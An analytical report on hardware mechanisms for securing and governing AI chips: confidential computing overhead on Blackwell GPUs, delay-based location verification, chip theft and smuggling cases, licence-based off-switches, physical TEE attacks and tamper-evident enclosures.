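| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Answering, patched software, varied lengths | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Long answers, patched software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Long answers, patched software | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
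| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Short answers, patched software | about 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Two in-house models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | Answering at a capped request rate | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Continuous answering, default settings | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma-4-26B | Continuous answering, default settings | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |

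The GPU itself is hardly slower. A B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with confidential computing on. The cost comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU, because every command and every piece of data has to cross an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer, which gives a simple rule for the time added to each step of generating text:

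added time per step ≈ commands per step × 12 microseconds

With vLLM, a widely used inference program, a small Qwen model needed about 185 commands per step. The rule predicts that this would add 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and the measured increase was 2.3. Output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, submitting all the commands together cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

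Much of the loss is a software problem. Inference programs normally copy data to and from the GPU while it works on something else. Yin and Wang found that confidential computing forces these copies to queue, so a technique that normally saves time slows inference down. Changing one setting raised a B300's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential computing. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8, which matters to a tenant that has to restart machines after a failure.

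Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, so the large effects are more trustworthy than the small ones. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test five times per setting but report a margin of about two percentage points for many other tests. They also assumed the security works and didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take.

Nvidia claims that Blackwell keeps up to 98% of its inference performance with confidential computing on. The independent results support that figure for well-configured systems, but not when a customer turns the feature on and changes nothing else. On its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia more cautiously promises "near-native performance" that depends on the workload, platform and configuration.

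Earlier tests on the H100, from the Hopper generation before Blackwell, found smaller performance losses. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) reported a loss below 5% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models, and it already identified data transfer as the bottleneck. That bottleneck limits newer chips more because everything around it has sped up. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software and workload lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and about 26% on the B300. Unless Nvidia speeds up the encrypted link as much as the chip, Rubin could have the same problem.

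### From one chip to a whole rack

Large models don't fit on one chip, so pieces of the weights, or results computed from them, travel between chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Protecting each chip separately would leave that traffic exposed.

Hopper's mode for several GPUs didn't encrypt NVLink, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Instead, the operator gave one tenant the whole group of connected GPUs, so that no other tenant shared the links. Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, which runs at nearly full speed according to the same reply. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 18% of bandwidth, depending on the type of transfer, and found that small messages between chips took about four times as long. Traffic between GPUs accounted for all of the slowdown from confidential training in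 their tests.

Encrypted links also let an operator divide a group of chips among several tenants. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants at once on a B300 server, each with two GPUs, and neither could see the other's chips. Four-GPU tenants started correctly, but Yin and Wang couldn't complete their computing tests on four or eight GPUs.

They also found that the tenant can't verify how the switches route traffic between the GPUs. The operator's software sets the routes, and neither that software nor the routing tables appear in the tenant's attestation evidence. Nvidia offers attestation for the switches as devices, but a genuine switch can still have the wrong routes. Anyone renting several B300s therefore has to trust the operator to set the routes correctly, though confidential computing is meant to avoid the need for that trust.

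Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the boundary to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and StorageReview writes that it encrypts data in transit on every bus. VentureBeat repeats the claim but reserves judgment on whether the attestation works reliably in production. These descriptions all rely on Nvidia's account of its own product. The two performance studies tested Blackwell, and neither measured confidential traffic between separate servers, which is needed for confidential training across many racks.

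Customer security and governance also overlap most in this area in rack-scale encryption. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes using encrypted connections to verify how many accelerators are working together and, if regulations authorize it, to cap the number. It says the same encryption could protect weights from unauthorized access. A customer who buys an encrypted rack to protect its weights has therefore paid for most of the hardware that such a scheme would need. But the cap is a separate rule about which chips may connect, and it does not help protect the weights.

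### Who is asking for it

Of the features discussed in the governance literature, confidential computing is the one security specialists most clearly want. RAND's experts disagreed about many things, but RAND reports overwhelming agreement on two points, one of which was confidential computing. Many of the experts raised it independently. In mid-2024 they considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

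The 2025 design paper, which Anthropic helped produce, is the most direct statement by a leading AI developer on using confidential computing to protect model weights. It explains how a developer could run its model on a cloud company's machines, or even on a customer's premises, without sharing the weights. The paper presents a design and lists risks, but it doesn't announce that Anthropic protects its own weights this way. RAND's 2026 report says most frontier developers might already follow the practices at its lower security levels. This is little evidence that they use confidential computing, which RAND's framework for weights doesn't require until level four.

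Cloud companies have started to offer confidential computing on AI chips. Google Cloud rents out H100s in confidential virtual machines, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven providers that are adopting Nvidia's version, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. The list shows that providers expect demand, but it doesn't show how many tenants turn the feature on.

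Some of the demand for confidential computing comes from people who want to keep their prompts private rather than from developers guarding a model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs every model it serves inside a TEE, has measured the overhead with partners including Meta, for the Llama models, and Workshop Labs, for Kimi K2-Thinking. The developers of these models had already published the weights, so confidential computing can protect only the data that users send and any private changes a customer makes to the model. This is a real benefit to customers, and it may turn out to be a larger market than protecting weights from theft.

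A survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, has the same ambiguity. VentureBeat reports that 18% of the organizations surveyed already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. The question covered confidential computing in general, not only on AI chips. In the same survey, 84% named difficulty validating attestation as a barrier, and the key service needs that validation to release a key safely.

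## Location verification and operating licences against chip theft

Confidential computing protects the model on a chip but doesn't prevent theft of the chip itself. Location verification might reveal that someone has moved a chip, and an operating licence might make a stolen chip useless. How much owners should want either feature depends partly on how common AI chip theft is.

### Recorded thefts and smuggling cases

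In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, within a day of their scheduled delivery to a Supermicro facility in San Jose. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes this case and a larger one from July 2025, when a truck carrying about $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products disappeared in Reno, Nevada. Police found the empty trailer two weeks later in California, about 280 miles away. The $15 million figure has no breakdown, so it's unclear how much of the load was for AI.

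Other cases are smaller or less certain. TechSpot relays a security consultant's account of two trucks that vanished in California after other drivers rammed their escort cars. One industry source said the trucks carried AI hardware, but Wired, which first reported the story, couldn't verify either incident. Police did recover eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, worth $550,000. Tom's Hardware describes two thefts of gaming GPUs, one from a factory in China in 2020 and one from a truck in 2021. All these thefts happened at a factory, in a warehouse or on the road, rather than in a working data center.

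Data on total losses are limited. Verisk CargoNet, a data company, counted $725 million of cargo theft of all kinds in 2025, and Overhaul, a supply-chain security firm, says electronics made up 22% of thefts. If electronics made up the same share of the value, they would account for about $160 million, including televisions and phones as well as AI chips. The true figure could be much higher because cargo theft has no single national crime category, so police may record a stolen truckload of servers as vehicle theft, according to Techstrong.it.

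Diversion appears to be far larger than theft. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CargoNet's total for all stolen cargo in the first three months of 2026 was $132 million. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the smuggling figure is an estimate of hidden trade while the theft figure covers only reported crimes. Individual cases are closer in size. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that four people were arrested over an alleged scheme to send hundreds of chips to China. At around $30,000 per chip, the California warehouse theft would also have involved a couple of hundred chips.

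Suspects in diversion cases are often people an ordinary security system would trust. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Supermicro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

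Chip theft can also lead to diversion. An Overhaul executive told Rogelberg that cargo theft rings smuggle goods to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, where the United States has tried to block exports of AI technology. In these cases, both the owner and the Commerce Department want the chips found.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Location verification usually works by timing a chip's signed reply to a challenge from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Because the signal has to make the trip twice, the chip can be no farther away than

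distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 12 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,800 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,200 km.

Only the 1,800 km bound is safe, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The 1,200 km bound assumes that the signal stayed in ordinary fibre. A microwave link sends signals through the air at nearly the vacuum speed, and stock traders already pay for such links to save a few milliseconds. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls the fibre speed conservative, which is true for normal internet traffic, because it takes indirect routes and waits in queues, but not for someone who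 builds a faster link to cheat. Estimates based on typical internet delays are weaker still. IAPS, the think tank that first worked out the delay-based proposal in detail, warns in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a cheater could beat these estimates with dark fibre, which is private cable that carries no other traffic.

A circle with a radius of 1,800 km around Singapore excludes mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, mainland India and the island of Hainan, whose southern tip is a little under 2,000 km away. It includes all of Malaysia, Brunei and Cambodia, and parts of Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. The 1,200 km circle would also exclude Bangkok, but not Phnom Penh or Ho Chi Minh City. A 12-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, but not whether it is in Malaysia or Thailand. The margin is small, because any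 reply slower than about 13 milliseconds could come from a chip on Hainan.

A slow reply proves very little, since the network may be congested or the operator may have added a delay. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence because a cheater can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer. The check can show that a chip is not in China but can't show that it is. That is still useful to the Commerce Department, which could focus its investigations on the chips that the check can't clear.

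Precision depends mostly on having a landmark nearby. In one of Alpay and Alpay's tests, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method accepted both Reykjavik and Sofia, the machine's claimed site. They then tested a rented B200 using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km through fibre, or about 120 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Together, the measurements put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all eleven false locations they tried.

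The timed response also has to come from the right chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker who holds a chip could extract its key and use it to answer from a decoy device. They propose identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences that change the order in which its parts finish a task. Their method identified 24 H200s correctly 98.8% of the time, and every time when they took the better of two runs. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract before it can calculate a distance. A cheater who finished 1% faster would save about 29 milliseconds, which could hide a move of more than 4,000 km.

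GPS would be far more precise, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS says an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

### What the check gives a robbed owner

If thieves took one of the four hundred chips in the Malaysian data center and plugged it in 50 km away, it would still pass the location check. The longer trip would add about half a millisecond to the reply. If the chip used to answer the Singapore server in 12 milliseconds, it would now answer in 12.5, and the safe bound would grow from 1,800 km to 1,875 km. IAPS suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, but concedes that ordinary network changes can cause them too.

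A missed check-in would reveal the theft much sooner, because the thieves have to unplug the chip to take it. If they leave a replica in its place, it can't sign the challenge, and a cheaper GPU would sign with the wrong identity. Attestation detects both substitutions, whether or not anyone measures the delay. It would also have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case if the inspectors had sent the servers a challenge.

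False alarms from replaced hardware should be rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, the Malaysian company would replace about two of its four hundred chips each year. Restarts and network faults would cause more missed check-ins, but most of those chips would soon check in again. Still, signed check-ins add a modest benefit, since an operator's ordinary monitoring software would also detect a missing GPU. They help most when an employee is involved in the theft and can falsify the inventory.

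Timing is the bigger problem. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks work only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so they can't detect diversion during shipping or warehousing. The checks can't detect theft at those stages either. All the recorded thefts described above took place before installation, so the stolen chips, including those in the California warehouse, could not have answered a challenge.

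An owner who mainly fears hijacked trucks will get more from a tracker in the crate than from a feature that starts working after delivery. In October 2023, the victim of a $4 million theft of Lenovo computers used tracking devices to follow the trailer across greater Los Angeles, and police recovered the load from a warehouse, according to LAPD's *Cargo Theft Arrest* (2023). Trackers can still fail, since thieves manipulate GPS signals.

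Location verification could still help find stolen chips if the new user connected them to the internet and let them reply to landmark servers. A user who knew the chips were stolen could block the replies. If the chips did reply, the owner would probably learn their country or region but not their address.

### Other uses of location data

Owners might use location checks to keep inventory. A company with chips in several countries could check its records without sending staff to read serial numbers, though attestation already covers most of this if the company knows which building each network connection leads to. Insurers might also want the data because they, like regulators, have reason to distrust owners. An owner could sell chips to a smuggler and then claim they were stolen, and a history of signed check-ins would help the insurer investigate.

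Data residency is a more established use. Some contracts and laws require data to stay in a particular country, and customers usually have to trust the cloud company to comply. APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes a system in which a user's browser asks a network of verifiers to time a server's replies to check where the server is. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, customers already use pings for this purpose. If the Canadian developer had promised to keep patient data in Malaysia, a landmark in Singapore would not help. A reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 0.7 milliseconds would put the chip within 105 km of the city, and therefore in Malaysia.

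A tenant checking data residency resembles a regulator more closely than a robbed owner does, because the tenant suspects the company that holds the machine, which could relay the messages. Alpay and Alpay designed their test for tenants whose rented GPUs lack vendor attestation. They argue that a timing fingerprint of the GPU prevents relaying because a different chip can't reproduce it. But they timed the host machine's network connection and took the GPU's fingerprint with a separate program, so an operator could apparently keep a host in the promised city and send the computing work to a GPU elsewhere. Even an accurate result shows only where the chip is, and the operator may store copies of the data in another country.

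Google provides the best evidence that an owner would want location checks for its own purposes. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two sources with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centers, for security purposes. Google didn't respond to Reuters, and the article doesn't explain how the tracking works or which threat it addresses. Google designs, owns and operates its in-house chips, so it gives up nothing by tracking them, whereas a cloud company that lets a chipmaker or a government track its chips gives an outsider information about where they are.

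### How a licence would stop a thief

An operating licence addresses theft more directly, since nobody has to find the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, sets out a design in which thousands of small security blocks each control some essential part of the chip, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block has a usage allowance, which works as follows:

1. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.
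2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Thieves have to cut the power to carry a chip away, so it arrives with no allowance. Chips stolen from a warehouse wouldn't have one either. The licence therefore works at the stage where location verification doesn't. The main design stores only public keys on the chip, so thieves couldn't get around the licence by extracting a secret. They would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

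Thieves could still sell a locked server's ordinary memory, which is in short supply. But most of an AI server's value is in its accelerators, and buyers would have little use for accelerators that don't run.

The same check can disable a chip that nobody has stolen, because it doesn't distinguish a thief from a lawful owner. Petrie lists several ways this could happen. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, the chips would never work again. If the network connection failed, they would stop when their allowance ran out. He recommends backup keys and licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies.

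A power cut would be harder to plan for. Every block would restart at zero and generate a new random number, so the owner couldn't store licences in advance. With a thousand blocks per chip, the Malaysian data center would need 400,000 new licences before its four hundred chips could resume work. A computer can sign that many quickly, but the issuer would have to be reachable and willing to provide them.

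Most of the protection against theft comes from the check at power-on. Making the licence expire while the chip is running adds almost nothing, unless thieves can keep the chips powered while moving them. Expiry is useful for stopping a chip that hasn't been moved, for instance when its owner has come under sanctions or is running a forbidden program. An owner who cares only about theft could therefore ask for a check at power-on and refuse a licence that expires.

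### Who issues the licence

Petrie leaves open who should issue licences, though his examples are domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement. The choice of issuer largely determines whom the feature serves.

| Issuer | Stops a thief? | Stops an owner who diverts chips? | Who can disable a lawful owner's chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | No | Only someone who steals or destroys the owner's key |
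| Chipmaker | Yes, once it knows of the theft | Only if it detects the diversion and refuses | The chipmaker, or a government that can give it orders |
| Regulator | Yes, once it knows of the theft | Only if it detects the diversion and refuses | The regulator |
| Any two of the three | Yes, unless the chipmaker and regulator both approve the thief's request | Only if the chipmaker and regulator both refuse | The chipmaker and regulator acting together |

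An owner who holds the key is protected from theft without depending on anyone else. But this arrangement doesn't help a regulator, because an owner who ships chips to a forbidden country can keep licensing them there. It would also require changes to Petrie's main design, which builds the public keys into the circuits at the factory, partly to prevent mistakes. Each buyer would need its own key in the chip and a way to transfer control to the next owner when it sold the chip.

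If the chipmaker issues the licences, an owner whose chips are stolen reports the theft and the chipmaker stops renewing the licences for those chips. The chipmaker would have to decide whether to believe the report, which might come from a seller in a payment dispute with the chip's new owner. It would also have to obey its own government, so a Malaysian cloud company using an American chipmaker's chips could lose its licences on the orders of the US government.

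Representative Bill Foster's 2025 proposal is close to the regulator's version. Reuters reported that his bill would direct US regulators to write rules that keep chips from booting unless they are licensed under export controls. Such a system might also stop thieves, but the owner would have to rely on officials to act quickly on a theft report and to keep licensing its other chips.

Requiring two of three parties to agree would prevent any one of them from disabling a chip alone. Petrie suggests a similar quorum to guard against key theft. The two-of-three requirement would reassure an owner who trusts either the chipmaker or the regulator, but not one who expects the chipmaker to do whatever the regulator asks.

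Mobile networks use a milder approach. Every phone has a unique number, and IAPS explains that a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices, though the phone still works. A chipmaker could similarly refuse to provide attestation, updates and repairs for chips that owners report stolen. That would lower their resale price without giving anyone the power to switch off a running data center. It would matter less to a buyer who only wants computing power and never needs to prove anything about the chip.

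### Evidence from phone locks

The closest real test of a theft lock is Activation Lock, which Apple introduced for iPhones in September 2013. Once an owner turns it on, nobody can erase and reuse the phone without the owner's password. MacRumors (2015) reported that in the next twelve months, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London.

These figures overstate what the lock achieved, because theft was falling anyway. According to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2013 to 2014, while those involving smartphones fell by 27% and those involving iPhones by 40%. If iPhone thefts had also fallen by 22%, there would have been 78 for every 100 the year before. There were actually 60, or 23% fewer. The same calculation for all smartphones gives a reduction of only about 6%.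 The lock's effect could be somewhat larger, since the citywide total includes phone thefts.

Some thieves seem to have switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products rose while robberies of Apple products fell, and New York's attorney general said criminals had learned to target devices without a lock. This is good evidence that thieves noticed the lock, so the first chipmaker to add a lock might partly protect its own customers at the expense of its competitors' customers.

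The data have other weaknesses. Inquirer's *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* shows that the cities compared different periods, and an earlier report had put London's fall at 24% instead of 50%. The officials who released the figures were also campaigning for phone makers to adopt locks. PYMNTS notes that Apple turned the lock on by default only in September 2014, so many iPhones didn't have it for most of the period. The lock may still have deterred thieves, since they couldn't tell which phones had it, but nobody measured how much of the fall came from locked phones.

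AI chip theft also differs from phone theft. A street thief probably can't defeat a phone's lock, but a ring with $7 million of chips could afford to hire engineers. Most phones are stolen after their owners have set them up, whereas the recorded chip thefts happened before the customer received the chips, so a chip lock would have to be on when the chips leave the factory. A fault in a licensing system would also do more harm than wrongly locking one person's phone, because it could stop thousands of chips that are working on the same job.

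The most important difference is who controls the lock. An iPhone's owner turns the lock on, holds the password and can remove the lock before selling the phone. While the owner has the phone, it keeps working without anyone else's permission. The phone figures are therefore moderately good evidence for a chip lock that the owner controls and that acts only at power-on. Such a lock would not stop the owner from selling the chips to a smuggler.

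## Where the customer's attacker and the regulator's attacker differ

CNAS's December 2024 paper claimed that protecting AI models and governing AI chips involve much the same threat model, which overstates the overlap if other features have the same gap as an owner-controlled theft lock. The threat model depends on who relies on the feature, because each party has a different attacker in mind.

### Who the attacker is

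| Feature | Tenant's attacker | Owner's attacker | Regulator's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Hackers, earlier tenants, the operator's staff | Hackers, hostile tenants | An owner that wants to remove other controls |
| Attestation | An operator that misdescribes the machine | Sellers of counterfeit or altered parts | An owner that answers for chips it no longer has |
| Confidential computing | The operator | Hackers and staff, if the owner runs its own model | An owner that misreports what a chip is running |
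| Location verification | An operator that moves the work abroad | Thieves | An owner that moves the chip |
| Operating licence | Nobody | Thieves | An owner that has lost permission to use the chip |

The security needs of regulators and customers overlap least where the chip's owner is concerned, because the regulator always treats the owner as the attacker and the owner never does. A drug company that runs chips in its own building may fear hackers, burglars and some of its employees, but it has no reason to buy hardware that resists the company itself.

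The customer's attacker and the regulator's attacker match most closely when the customer is a tenant, because tenants also distrust whoever holds the machine. The Canadian developer and the Commerce Department would both want to know if the Malaysian cloud company was attesting for one chip while using another, and the same signed report could help them both. The attackers no longer match if the department suspects the tenant too. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that parties who distrust each other in a commercial setting may collude in a governance one, or may be the same organization.

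The regulator's attacker also has more time. A tenant needs protection while its weights are on the machine, perhaps for a few months, but a location check or licence has to hold for all the years that the chip is worth smuggling. The owner can spend those years taking chips apart in private, ruining a few and trying again.

A single failure, however, harms the regulator less than the customer. A weight thief needs only one weak machine, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy. A smuggler with four hundred chips has to defeat the location check on each of them, since each has its own key. The Commerce Department could lose several chips without much harm to its policy. This advantage disappears if the smuggler finds a software flaw, because the same exploit would then work on every chip.

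Regulators may also need to cover more ground. A tenant wants a report on the machines it rents, but a government enforcing a limit on AI training would have to account for every chip on a site. Gloria Z notes that an operator could pass attestation for one virtual machine while running a second, unmonitored one on the same hardware. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity:

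0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No tenant would notice, because every tenant's own machine would be working as promised.

### Three adversarial settings

CNAS's January 2024 report sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers will spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot and don't mind being caught.

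A cloud company with well-known customers to lose would probably belong in the first setting. The smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors belongs in the second. The recipients of those chips in China belong in the third, because US officials had little left to threaten them with. The same chip can therefore need different protection after it crosses a border.

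CNAS says that vendors don't typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, so commercial security suits only the minimally adversarial setting when the attacker holds the hardware. The goal is much stronger protection against remote attackers. Confidential computing should protect a model even from a well-funded, openly hostile hacker who controls the operating system. The three settings describe an attacker's budget and caution but not their access, which is where commercial and governance needs differ most.

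Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looks at what different attackers could do. Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which secure boot and signed firmware can address in principle. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically. States have laboratories that can probe and edit a chip's circuits, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for them. In Ansari's view, the more serious threat from a state is a back door inserted during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run. Customers and regulators have equal reason to fear such a back door.

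### When the attacker holds the machine

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the confidential computing in its main processor. Their first attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which one of the groups published in October, works on current Intel and AMD products. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the protected virtual machine in the server's processor, and that group told SecurityWeek that TEE.fail also breaks GPU attestation.

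Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, but notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. This requirement would stop a cleaner who has only physical access to the machine, but not a dishonest operator, who installed the operating system. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way processors encrypt their memory, and concludes that a fix requires hardware changes.

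The vendors responded that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its position that these attacks were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for the same reason. CNAS's December paper quotes Nvidia describing "sophisticated physical attacks" on its Hopper GPUs as out of scope too.

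Vendors do try to stop simpler physical attacks. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes memory from a machine and reads it later, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The encrypted link between the processor and the GPU also helps against physical attacks, according to the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The exclusions cover more invasive attacks, such as tampering with a running machine's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, gives the example of opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections.

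*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that under these exclusions the tenant distrusts whoever runs the cloud software but trusts whoever holds the hardware not to attack it, although the two are usually the same company. It concludes that the 2025 attacks confirm that vendors were right to leave physical attacks out of scope. Schneier on Security takes the opposite view, that these products should withstand physical access above all. The vendors have been consistent, but a customer who bought the feature to avoid trusting the operator still has to trust it not to attack the hardware, which is the hardest part to check.

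Tenants have a partial remedy. An attestation report contains no evidence about whether the building keeps attackers away from the machine, so *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in the provider's data center. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that the organization running the machine endorse it. The Canadian developer might reasonably accept such a statement from Google or Microsoft, but the Commerce Department would learn very little from one signed by a shell company it suspects of smuggling.

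The commercial exclusions can also carry over into designs for oversight. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to the properties of large generative models, also leaves physical attacks out of scope, including swapping one GPU for another. A company checking a supplier it mostly trusts can reasonably assume that such attacks won't happen, but a regulator can't, because smugglers swap hardware.

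### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

Anti-tamper measures could close part of this gap, and O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds:

- Tamper-evident measures don't stop an attack but let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that it happened.
- Tamper-resistant measures make an attack too expensive for some attackers.
- Tamper-respondent measures react when they detect an attack, for example by deleting keys.
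- Tamper-proof measures make an attack impossible for every relevant attacker.

Tamper evidence is the least demanding, and the CNAS January report suggests it as the next step where officials can occasionally inspect the chips. It works by deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the condition under which an attacker who wants to stay hidden will decide not to cheat:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

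Suppose the Malaysian company tampers with 20 of its 400 chips, and an inspector examines 20 at random. The inspector has about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the company stood to gain $30,000 per altered chip, or $600,000 in total, a penalty above roughly $920,000 would make it lose money on average. With only four altered chips, the chance of detection falls to 19%, but the harm is also smaller.

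The calculation fails if the penalty can't reach the culprit. A shell company has few assets to seize, and its owners can replace it in days. A seal also doesn't deter a buyer in China who already has the chip and doesn't care whether it looks damaged. Inspection only works if the inspector is looking at the right hardware, and the replicas in the Supermicro case show that this isn't guaranteed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats guards and inspections as prerequisites, and doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone.

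Against an open attacker, the chip needs an enclosure that resists tampering or responds to it. O'Gara and colleagues describe several designs. One surrounds the electronics with a mesh that detects breaks. Another sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections. A third derives an encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure alters those variations, so the device can no longer compute the key or decrypt whatever it protects. This works without a battery, so an attacker can't defeat it by cutting the power before breaking in.

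These techniques come mostly from smart cards and other small devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Researchers haven't yet tested the existing methods extensively on such chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that some of the equipment for attacking chips is getting cheaper.

Petrie's off-switch design instead spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip because, as he concedes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, his earlier firmware-based licence could fall to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. Ansari doubts that the roughly 40,000 transistors Petrie allows per block leave enough room for protection against attacks that measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. A single enclosure can concentrate its defences, but an attacker then has only one barrier to defeat.

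CNAS's December paper argues that imperfect enclosures can deter tampering if breaking in is expensive or might destroy the chip. That is probably right for a smuggler, who wants hundreds of working chips, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose model is worth far more than the machine that holds it.

### Who would pay for hardening

Without a mandate, owners have little reason to pay for an enclosure that locks them out of their own machines, especially when it also hinders repairs. Some owners want to know whether hardware was tampered with during delivery, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that vendors provide ways to detect this. But keeping a machine sealed for years in a suspect's possession is much more demanding than sealing it for shipping.

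Tenants have more to gain, but they can also take the cheaper option of renting from a reputable company with good guards. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are much better protected against physical attack. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure, concluded in *T-time attack analysis* (2025) that an attack on Intel's technology didn't directly affect its products, because it trusted its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. That was a software attack by the operator, which confidential computing is supposed to prevent. If a company that depends on the technology trusts its hosts this much, many ordinary tenants will probably trust the guards too, but a regulator can't, because the guards work for the owner.

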